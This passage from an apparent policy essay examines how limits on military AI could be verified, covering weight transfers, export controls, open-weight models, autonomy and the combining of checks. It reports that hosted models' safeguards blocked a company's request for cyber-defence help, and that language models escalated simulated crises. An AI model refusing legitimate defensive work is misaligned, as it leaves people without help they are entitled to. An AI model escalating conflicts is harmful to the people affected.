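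The company could make each customer's copy slightly different, so that a stray copy could be traced to its source. But someone would have to find the copy first, and retraining might blur the differences. Detecting use is more realistic, since a stored copy does nothing until someone loads it onto enough chips to run it.

### Theft and imitation

A state that can steal weights doesn't need anyone to transfer them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The researchers concluded that reaching that level would take much more investment over several years.

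A state that breaks a limit on sharing weights could also claim that they were stolen. If an American model turned up in an ally's headquarters, the US government could accuse the ally of theft, and the ally could blame a contractor. A verifier would need evidence of who moved the file as well as where it ended up. States could agree on minimum security standards for weights, but inspecting a company's defences would reveal their weaknesses to a rival.

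A state can also acquire much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. Distillation, or training a new model on another's answers, needs only ordinary server access. It produces new weights, so comparing files would not expose it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has frequently accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it, and that Anthropic described stronger defences in October. A transfer ban that left server access open would depend on such defences working, and a rival would find it hard to tell whether a company was really trying to prevent distillation.

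### Access that the supplier can withdraw

A supplier that keeps the weights on its own servers avoids the problem of the second copy and can end access quickly when it chooses. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that day. No order could have had the same effect if those customers had held the weights.

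The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for "trusted partners", whom Reddie (2026) describes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* as major American firms and government agencies. Officials lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

This power to cut off access also makes foreign armies wary of relying on that access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. These allies had no part in the dispute, and Anthropic says even its own letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A general who plans a campaign with a model on foreign servers must consider that the supplier's government may oppose the campaign.

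Anthropic also keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, which is sensible for a public service but awkward for a defence ministry. A hosted model may also refuse to help. According to @IT, when the AI company Hugging Face came under cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It defended itself instead with GLM, a Chinese model with public weights. An army has at least as much reason to want a model that nobody else can switch off or restrict.

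Logs are also limited evidence, because a military can use a contractor's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also reach models indirectly, through company software and automated agents. Anthropic suspended access for everyone instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. A supplier that investigated its customers could enforce a rule against foreign military users fairly well, but, as with OpenAI's contract, a rival government would not see any of the enforcement.

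### How the United States controlled weights, then stopped

American export law treats possession and access differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving someone the weights is probably a "release" of technology, which the government can control even when the recipient is a foreigner in the United States. A person who types a question into Fable never sees the weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that distillation makes access nearly as good as possession, but the same rules exclude finished software from this kind of control even though engineers can sometimes recover its source code.

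In January 2025, BIS tried to control possession directly through its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which created a category for model weights that developers had not published, if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters would need a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would normally approve licences for 18 destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them elsewhere. In the rule, BIS also warned cloud companies that if they helped foreign customers train such models, the weights might be exported without a licence.

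This was a transfer ban with exceptions, and it would have been hard for another state to verify. An inspector with a file of weights can count them but can't tell how many operations went into training them, so checking the threshold would have depended on the developer's records. A company needed a licence to send its best model to a foreign ministry, but the control did not apply to published weights, which anyone could download.

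The control had little chance to work, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that officials were told not to enforce it. Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, noted in a mid-year review that the rule had still not been formally rescinded. The June order against Anthropic therefore relied on a different power, which lets BIS tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig call the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

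BIS (2026) announced a replacement on 15 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule took effect four days later and formally removed the control on weights. The main changes it lists include no new control on weights. The rule deals with computing power that companies rent from data centres abroad. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. The rule affects models only indirectly, for example when a data centre's customer uses the chips to supply models to a Chinese company.

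Even this rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. For an arms control negotiator, the direction of policy perhaps matters more than the legal details. The United States, which has the most to lose from the spread of frontier weights, dropped its general control on them and went back to controlling chips.

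### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A transfer ban can withhold only what the recipient can't get elsewhere. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are not far behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind.

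Other tests show a longer lag. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open model on Epoch's index was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These figures cover different models and tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware expects that the gap may grow to nine months because Chinese laboratories are losing access to rented chips and to the model answers they may have used for distillation.

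A delay of three to nine months would matter little to an army that takes a year to approve and install new software. According to @IT, RedMonk suggests judging a model by whether it is good enough for the job instead of how far it trails the leader, and judges that open models had become good enough for practical work by July 2026 at the latest. RedMonk was writing about businesses, but armies do similar work when they draft orders and summarise reports. The delay probably matters more in cyber operations, where an attacker with a better model may find a flaw months before the defender does.

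Military researchers have already adapted open models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not take back the weights it had released. The case shows that armies are interested in open models and can adapt them. It is little evidence of what units use in the field, because the researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

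A release ban would close this route for future models, but it has powerful opponents. @IT reports that the White House hinted in July at banning American companies from using Chinese models, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A letter opposing restrictions on open models gathered 235 corporate signatories within days, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. China sees open models as a way to reach its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the state funds several of their developers. Under a ban, China would lose a source of influence and the United States would lose much less, because nearly all the largest and most capable open models are Chinese.

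### Slowing third countries but not rivals

With a transfer ban alone, a country that can't train frontier models can still download one that is three to nine months old. If states also stopped all publication of frontier weights, the country would keep the models it already had, but its lag would grow to 15 to 21 months after a year. It could partly catch up by improving those models, stealing weights or paying for server access, which a supplier could withdraw.

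The United States and China each train their own frontier models, so neither needs the other's weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a widely used comparison of text models. American models have since moved ahead again, but a Chinese planning staff would still lose nothing under a ban on transfers from America. It would be restricted only if China accepted a ban on using its own models, for which the evidence is weakest.

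The two countries might still want a transfer ban for the same reason the nuclear powers wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Neither gains if a smaller state or an armed group acquires a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Each could also watch the other's clients for signs of a transfer. But they also compete for allies, and a planning model is a cheap gift that leaves the giver no worse equipped. A transfer ban is probably more credible for cyber models that could be turned against the supplier than for software that helps a friendly army move its trucks.

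### What buyers of AI-enabled weapons can test

Most states will buy military AI rather than build it, and they have to rely on the supplier's account of what it does. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a policy brief by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah on AI-enabled weapons in Africa. Buyers there often can't check how a weapon identifies targets, when it holds fire or whether its safeguards are still active. A 2025 study counted 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024. Not all of these use AI, but buyers have the same difficulty checking any function that depends on software.

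Gor and Yeboah want African states to write common conditions into their contracts. Suppliers would declare autonomous functions and limits on targeting, give access to test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes. The buyer could suspend or end the contract if a claim proved false. Because few states could afford their own laboratories, regional assessors would examine sensitive systems under controlled access. Gor and Yeboah cite the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for sharing such work.

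The scheme doesn't need a global treaty, and it gives both sides a reason to cooperate, since the supplier wants the sale and the buyer wants a weapon that works. A buyer with only one willing supplier would have little power to insist on the tests, so Gor and Yeboah want states to negotiate together. Buyers would learn more from the tests about their own weapons than about the models the supplier's forces use. The tests could also help enforce a transfer ban by recording which models suppliers had delivered, although a buyer that had secretly obtained a frontier model would not want to show it to the assessors.

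A strict transfer ban could also make the assessors' work harder. To protect its weights, a supplier might deliver a sealed device or connect the weapon to a model on the supplier's own servers. Assessors could then watch how the weapon behaved in trials but could not retrain the model or examine it for hidden abilities. If the model ran on the supplier's servers, they might not know when it had changed. Gor and Yeboah's proposed contracts would require verification at delivery and after every update, but a buyer can insist on the later checks only if it knows an update has happened.

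## Which dangers does each limit cover, and can several be combined?

Negotiators who replace a limit on generality with a rule that is easier to verify may end up preventing a different danger from the one that worried them. For example, a ban on transferring weights would still allow the United States and China to use the models they train themselves, and a limit on autonomy would still allow an AI agent to make plans as long as an officer approves them.

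| Limit | What inspectors observe | Who must reveal it | Secrets exposed | How soon a violation shows | Danger covered | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrowness** | Training records, test results, weights | The army that uses the model | What its systems can do and how to fool them | Often after the model is in use, or never | General models that behave unpredictably | The army loads another model after the inspection |
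| **Computing power** | Chips, electricity use, training jobs, memory in weapons | Chip makers, data-centre owners, armies | Sites of data centres, parts of weapon designs | Possibly during construction for a large site, perhaps never for a small one | New models with greater abilities | Small or existing models need few chips |
| **Deployment** | Models on declared machines, records of use | Headquarters and other users | Plans and the questions officers ask | When inspectors open the records, perhaps months later | AI in the most dangerous roles and places | Staff use a machine that inspectors don't know about |
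| **Autonomy** | A human command for each attack | The army that attacks | Times of attacks, quality of cameras | Months after the attack | Weapons that choose targets alone | The operator approves whatever the software proposes |
| **Access to weights** | Published files, transfers, large groups of chips | Developers and recipients | Customers and security measures | At once for publication, perhaps never for a secret transfer | Spread of frontier models to more armies and groups | States train their own models or download slightly older ones |

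### Three systems under five limits

The first of three imaginary systems is a munition that uses a narrow classifier to find missile launchers and attacks them without human approval. The second is a general planning agent that runs in a headquarters data centre and proposes operations, which an officer approves or rejects. The third is a drone carrying a small general model, distilled from a frontier model, so it can follow spoken orders, read road signs and change its route when a bridge is down.

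| Limit | Classifier that fires alone | Planning agent at headquarters | Small general model on a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrowness** | Allows it | Bans it if the rule covers headquarters | Bans it |
| **Computing power** | Allows it | Bans training a new one above the cap, allows an existing one | A training cap allows it, a tight memory limit bans it |
| **Deployment** | Allows it, except where AI-guided weapons are illegal | Bans it if planning is a listed function | Bans it if general models must stay in data centres |
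| **Autonomy** | Bans it | Allows it | Bans it only if it attacks without approval |
| **Access to frontier weights** | Allows it | Bans it only if armies may not use frontier models, or if the model came from abroad | Allows it |

Only a limit on autonomy reliably bans the classifier. Suppose the classifier mistakes one civilian truck in a thousand for a launcher. If a batch of these munitions examines 5,000 civilian trucks, it will attack about five of them, and nobody will have had a chance to stop the attacks. A narrowness limit allows these munitions, and might encourage them by making classifiers the only AI that armies may put on weapons.

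The planning agent is the hardest of the three to restrict. Language models in similar roles escalated simulated crises, yet a limit on autonomy allows the agent because an officer signs each plan. A training cap also allows the agent if it existed before the agreement. Some versions of the other limits ban it, but inspectors could enforce those only with evidence from inside headquarters or classified networks, where armies are least willing to admit them.

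Like the distilled staff assistant considered earlier, the drone's model could take far too little training to trigger monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty. Lamberth and Scharre point out that running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and suggest that export controls on chips may need matching controls on trained models above some threshold of training compute. Both controls together would still not cover the drone, because its model needs few chips and falls below any likely threshold.

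A tight memory limit on the drone would work better, because the model would not fit and inspectors would only have to count memory chips.

On paper, a broad limit on generality and a limit on autonomy would together ban all three systems. Negotiators who wanted better evidence of compliance might instead combine a limit on autonomy with a training cap and a memory limit on small weapons. This combination would ban the classifier and the drone's model but let every army keep the planning agents it already has.

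### When the thing inspectors can check is not the danger

The more verifiable package doesn't cover the planning agent because it relies on proxy limits, which restrict what inspectors can count instead of what a model can do. Once a rule restricts a proxy, people also have a reason to redesign around it. Harack and colleagues point out that after the United States limited chip sales to China, NVIDIA built several new chips for the Chinese market.

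A limit's usefulness depends on how much of the danger it covers and how often states obey it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planning agents cause 70 per cent of the danger and models aboard weapons cause the other 30 per cent. If states obey a memory limit on weapons nine times out of ten, it removes 27 per cent of the danger. A narrowness limit on both kinds of system removes 50 per cent even if states obey it only half the time. If weapons cause 80 per cent of the danger instead, the memory limit removes 72 per cent and is clearly better. Nobody has measured these shares, so negotiators would have to argue about them before they could say which limit was better. The calculation also leaves out which states disobey. If one side keeps the narrowness limit and the other doesn't, the side that keeps it may be worse off than with no limit at all.

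Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless make a good case for some proxies. They suggest limits on features that outsiders can see and armies can't easily change, such as a weapon's size, weight, power, endurance or payload. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones instead of trying to verify that the permitted ones were "dumb". Similarly, several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, whatever the warhead, because a rule that covered only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to check.

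Missiles were a good proxy for warheads because a warhead is of little use without something to carry it, and because missiles are large and slow to build. A ban on armed small drones has the first advantage, since a swarm can't kill anyone without weapons. The ban would cover both the classifier and the distilled model, as long as small drones carried them.

But arming a small drone is much quicker than building a missile. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe note that fighters in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. They expect AI to shorten such conversions from months to hours. A ban would also take away the remotely piloted drones that Russia and Ukraine have each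 built in enormous numbers, so armies would give up a great deal to remove a danger that only some drones pose.

Lamberth and Scharre also propose rules on visible behaviour. States could agree how autonomous warships must act near other ships and signal before using force. A captain could see whether an approaching vessel followed these rules, regardless of whether it ran a narrow model, a general one or ordinary software. The rules would directly address one danger, an accidental clash at sea. But Lamberth and Scharre concede that an owner can change a system's behaviour quickly with a software update, so good conduct in peacetime is weak evidence of how a ship will behave in war.

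Proxies work best when the danger can't occur without the thing that inspectors observe. A swarm needs explosives, and training a new frontier model from scratch takes a great deal of computation. Proxies work less well for an existing planning agent, because it has no payload and needs only some chips that look like those in any other data centre. Outsiders can't observe its behaviour either.

### Adding checks and adding rules

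If no single limit is good enough, negotiators can combine several, but the benefit depends on whether the limits fail for the same reasons. Suppose one check finds 40 of every 100 violations and another finds 30. If the checks are independent, the second finds 30 per cent of the 60 that the first misses, which is 18, so together they find 58. They find only 40 if the second check finds nothing the first misses, and 70 if they never find the same violation.

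Harack and colleagues call this parallel verification. In their example, a cheater has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another, so only a 1 per cent chance of getting past both. They stress that this holds only if the mechanisms are fully independent.

Many of the checks on military AI can fail together. Inspectors who audit chip use, sample records of a model's answers or test machines for copied weights all start from a list of declared machines, so they would all miss a secret server room.

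Suppose that half of all violations happen on undeclared machines, where neither check works. The two checks must then catch 60 and 80 per cent of violations on declared machines to catch 30 and 40 per cent overall. Together they catch 92 per cent of violations on declared machines, but only 46 per cent of the total, and adding more checks on those machines could never raise the total above 50 per cent. Even 46 per cent is optimistic, because a state that plans to cheat and knows that inspectors can't see undeclared machines will use them every time.

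Inspectors would therefore gain more from evidence that doesn't depend on declarations, such as a defector, unexplained electricity use or the wreckage of a drone. They could also use one measure to protect another, which Harack and colleagues call compound verification. For example, tampering with a chip might defeat its security features, so inspectors could make tampering harder by monitoring chips from the factory to the data centre.

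Extra checks also cause more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 10 per cent of compliant systems, together they wrongly flag 19 per cent. Extra checks may also reveal more secrets. A rival that learns how much memory a drone has, when an army attacks and how many chips it owns can combine these facts to infer things that none would reveal alone. Harack and colleagues warn that a combination of mechanisms can threaten a state's security more than any single one, although tools that analyse data without revealing it would reduce the problem.

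Unlike a second check for the same violation, a second rule does not help inspectors catch a system that breaks only the first rule. Suppose inspectors find 30 per cent of narrowness violations and 40 per cent of autonomy violations. A drone that carries a general model and attacks without approval breaks both rules, so independent checks have a 58 per cent chance of catching it. The planning agent breaks only the narrowness limit, so the chance of catching it stays at 30 per cent. The limit on autonomy does, however, extend the agreement to the classifier.

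More rules also make an agreement harder to follow. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated treaties, but only two states had to agree, and the treaties restricted what they built in peacetime instead of how they fought. A package of AI limits would therefore be more workable between the United States and China than in a convention with more than a hundred members. It would also be more workable if it mostly covered the AI that armies train and install, because rules about use in battle have a worse record.

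### Keeping narrowness as a declared norm

States could verify some limits and declare others without inspection. For example, the United States and China might let inspectors check large training runs and sealed records of drone attacks. Each might also declare that it uses only narrow systems on weapons and in nuclear early warning.

The declaration would still give an officer or engineer grounds to object to a general system. An accidental discovery, such as a leaked contract or a captured drone, might also be enough to show that a government had lied. Without a declaration, it would show only that the government owned a general model.

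The ban on blinding lasers suggests where a norm of narrowness could hold. CNAS attributes part of the ban's success to its narrow scope. Armies gave up lasers that blind permanently but kept "dazzlers" that blind temporarily, so they lost little on the battlefield. On a small munition, a good classifier could similarly replace a general model. Headquarters staff have no obvious substitute for a planning agent, because they want it for tasks that nobody listed in advance. The norm would thus be most likely to hold on weapons and least likely at headquarters, where the other limits also leave the largest gap.

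An unverified norm could also damage the verified part of an agreement. If one side suspected the other of breaking the norm, it might stop admitting inspectors to its data centres. Negotiators could add a clause stating that doubts about the norm don't release anyone from the verified limit. A government that believed its rival had gained a large advantage would probably ignore the clause, but it might keep inspections going when suspicions were smaller.

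### Starting with declarations

An agreement could begin with weak checks and strengthen them later, so that neither side has to reveal a lot at once.

Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic escrow, in which each state cryptographically commits to a list, perhaps of its military data centres and the general models in them, and later reveals some of the entries. Inspectors could choose the entries at random or ask about a particular place.

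Suppose a state lists 200 sites and lies about five of them. If inspectors open 20 entries at random, they have about a 41 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry, but they would have to visit the site to notice the lie. Random choice can't reveal a site that the state left off the list. To find one, the rival would have to suspect a particular building and demand proof that it was on the list.

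The delay between commitment and disclosure could shrink over time, say from two years to three months. Harack and colleagues warn that the original declaration might be a lie, which nobody would notice for years if inspectors never opened any entries. The early phase would deter little, but it would let both sides practise the procedures on outdated information.

States could also exempt a few sites at first and reduce the number later. The number and size of the exempt sites might show roughly how much of a state's computing power serves its military. But an exempt site is an obvious place to cheat, for example by carrying out a banned training run.

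A third option is to change who inspects. Neutral inspectors could go first and pass only limited findings to the rival, whose own experts would take over once both governments were comfortable. If no suitable neutral body existed, the rival's experts could inspect first and neutral inspectors could take over later.

History gives some support to starting small, since arms agreements often build on earlier ones, as Lamberth and Scharre observe. For example, the campaign against landmines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible. But they also count more than 15 meetings of the leading military powers on arms control between 1868 and 1938, which produced only modest results. Armies are adopting general models much faster than those negotiations moved, and they give up weapons less readily once they rely on them. If a narrowness limit came only in the last phase of a slow agreement,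 general models might already be in every headquarters. Delay would weaken a limit on future training runs less.

### Is arms control the wrong tool for AI?

Some analysts reject AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, which makes no sense for a general-purpose technology. They say the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They add that the real competition between states is over chips, weights, electricity and engineers, none of which is suited to inspections or ceilings. They disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and that they edited it.

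The objection is strong against a narrowness limit, since inspectors can't count abilities, but weaker against limits on chips, which are physical objects. Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy depends on controlling chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, the tools to make them and cloud access to them.

Denial doesn't need China's cooperation. Lamberth and Scharre add that it can work even if some chips get through, because a state needs many chips to train a leading model. But catching smugglers is harder than inspecting a declared data centre, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe current enforcement as leaky. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted NVIDIA chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud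 services. Denial also does nothing about the planning agents that Chinese forces can already run.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American law would hold the United States to an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China complied. They think Beijing favours AI arms control because it is behind in models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements as precedents.

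They have a point that a secret American programme would have to get past contractors, congressional committees and journalists, while a Chinese one would face fewer such obstacles. That is a good reason to demand more evidence from China and to avoid agreements that rest on declarations alone, but it doesn't show that no evidence could be enough. The German case is mainly about a failure to punish, since Dodge and Hochberg say that the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. The same weakness would ruin even an agreement with perfect verification, because a country would have little to lose from being caught cheating.

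At least one arms control treaty, START, made it easier for the United States to learn about the weapons it covered, although Dodge and Hochberg also claim that such treaties made this harder. According to Harack and colleagues, START required each side to broadcast the data from its missile test flights unencrypted, so that the other could listen in.

CNAS argues that few agreements are free of violations, but even partly successful ones can reduce civilian deaths or make a crisis more stable. States have also given up weapons that had some military use. Most have refrained from using gas, for example, even though the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. But gas rarely seemed likely to decide a war. A partly successful agreement is much less reassuring to a government that expects a secret AI system to give its rival a decisive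 lead.

The contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues are less hostile to cooperation, but its editors report broad agreement that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most contributors use AGI to mean AI that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people. Vaynman and Volpe use their "dead zone" argument to reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, so states could accept inspections there that they would refuse for AI.

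Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI. Members might have to put a digital watermark in every military system or run it on dedicated chips. Companies would join to keep their customers. Vaynman and Volpe point to the American chemical industry, which accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

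A watermark would show that a system was military, but not that it was narrow. A planning agent hidden on civilian servers would also not carry one. Dedicated chips would help more, because inspectors could count them and would have fewer machines to examine. The cartel could therefore make other limits easier to verify, but it would not replace them.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that an agreement is possible if a secret lead would be brief and bring only small benefits, and if the rules don't force companies to reveal information that matters to their country's security. James Fearon, another contributor, gives some reason to think the benefits would be limited. He argues that even AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or block all retaliation. Karl Mueller adds in his chapter that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A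 government that expects general AI to decide the next war will be tempted to cheat, and will expect its rival to cheat, even if Fearon is right.
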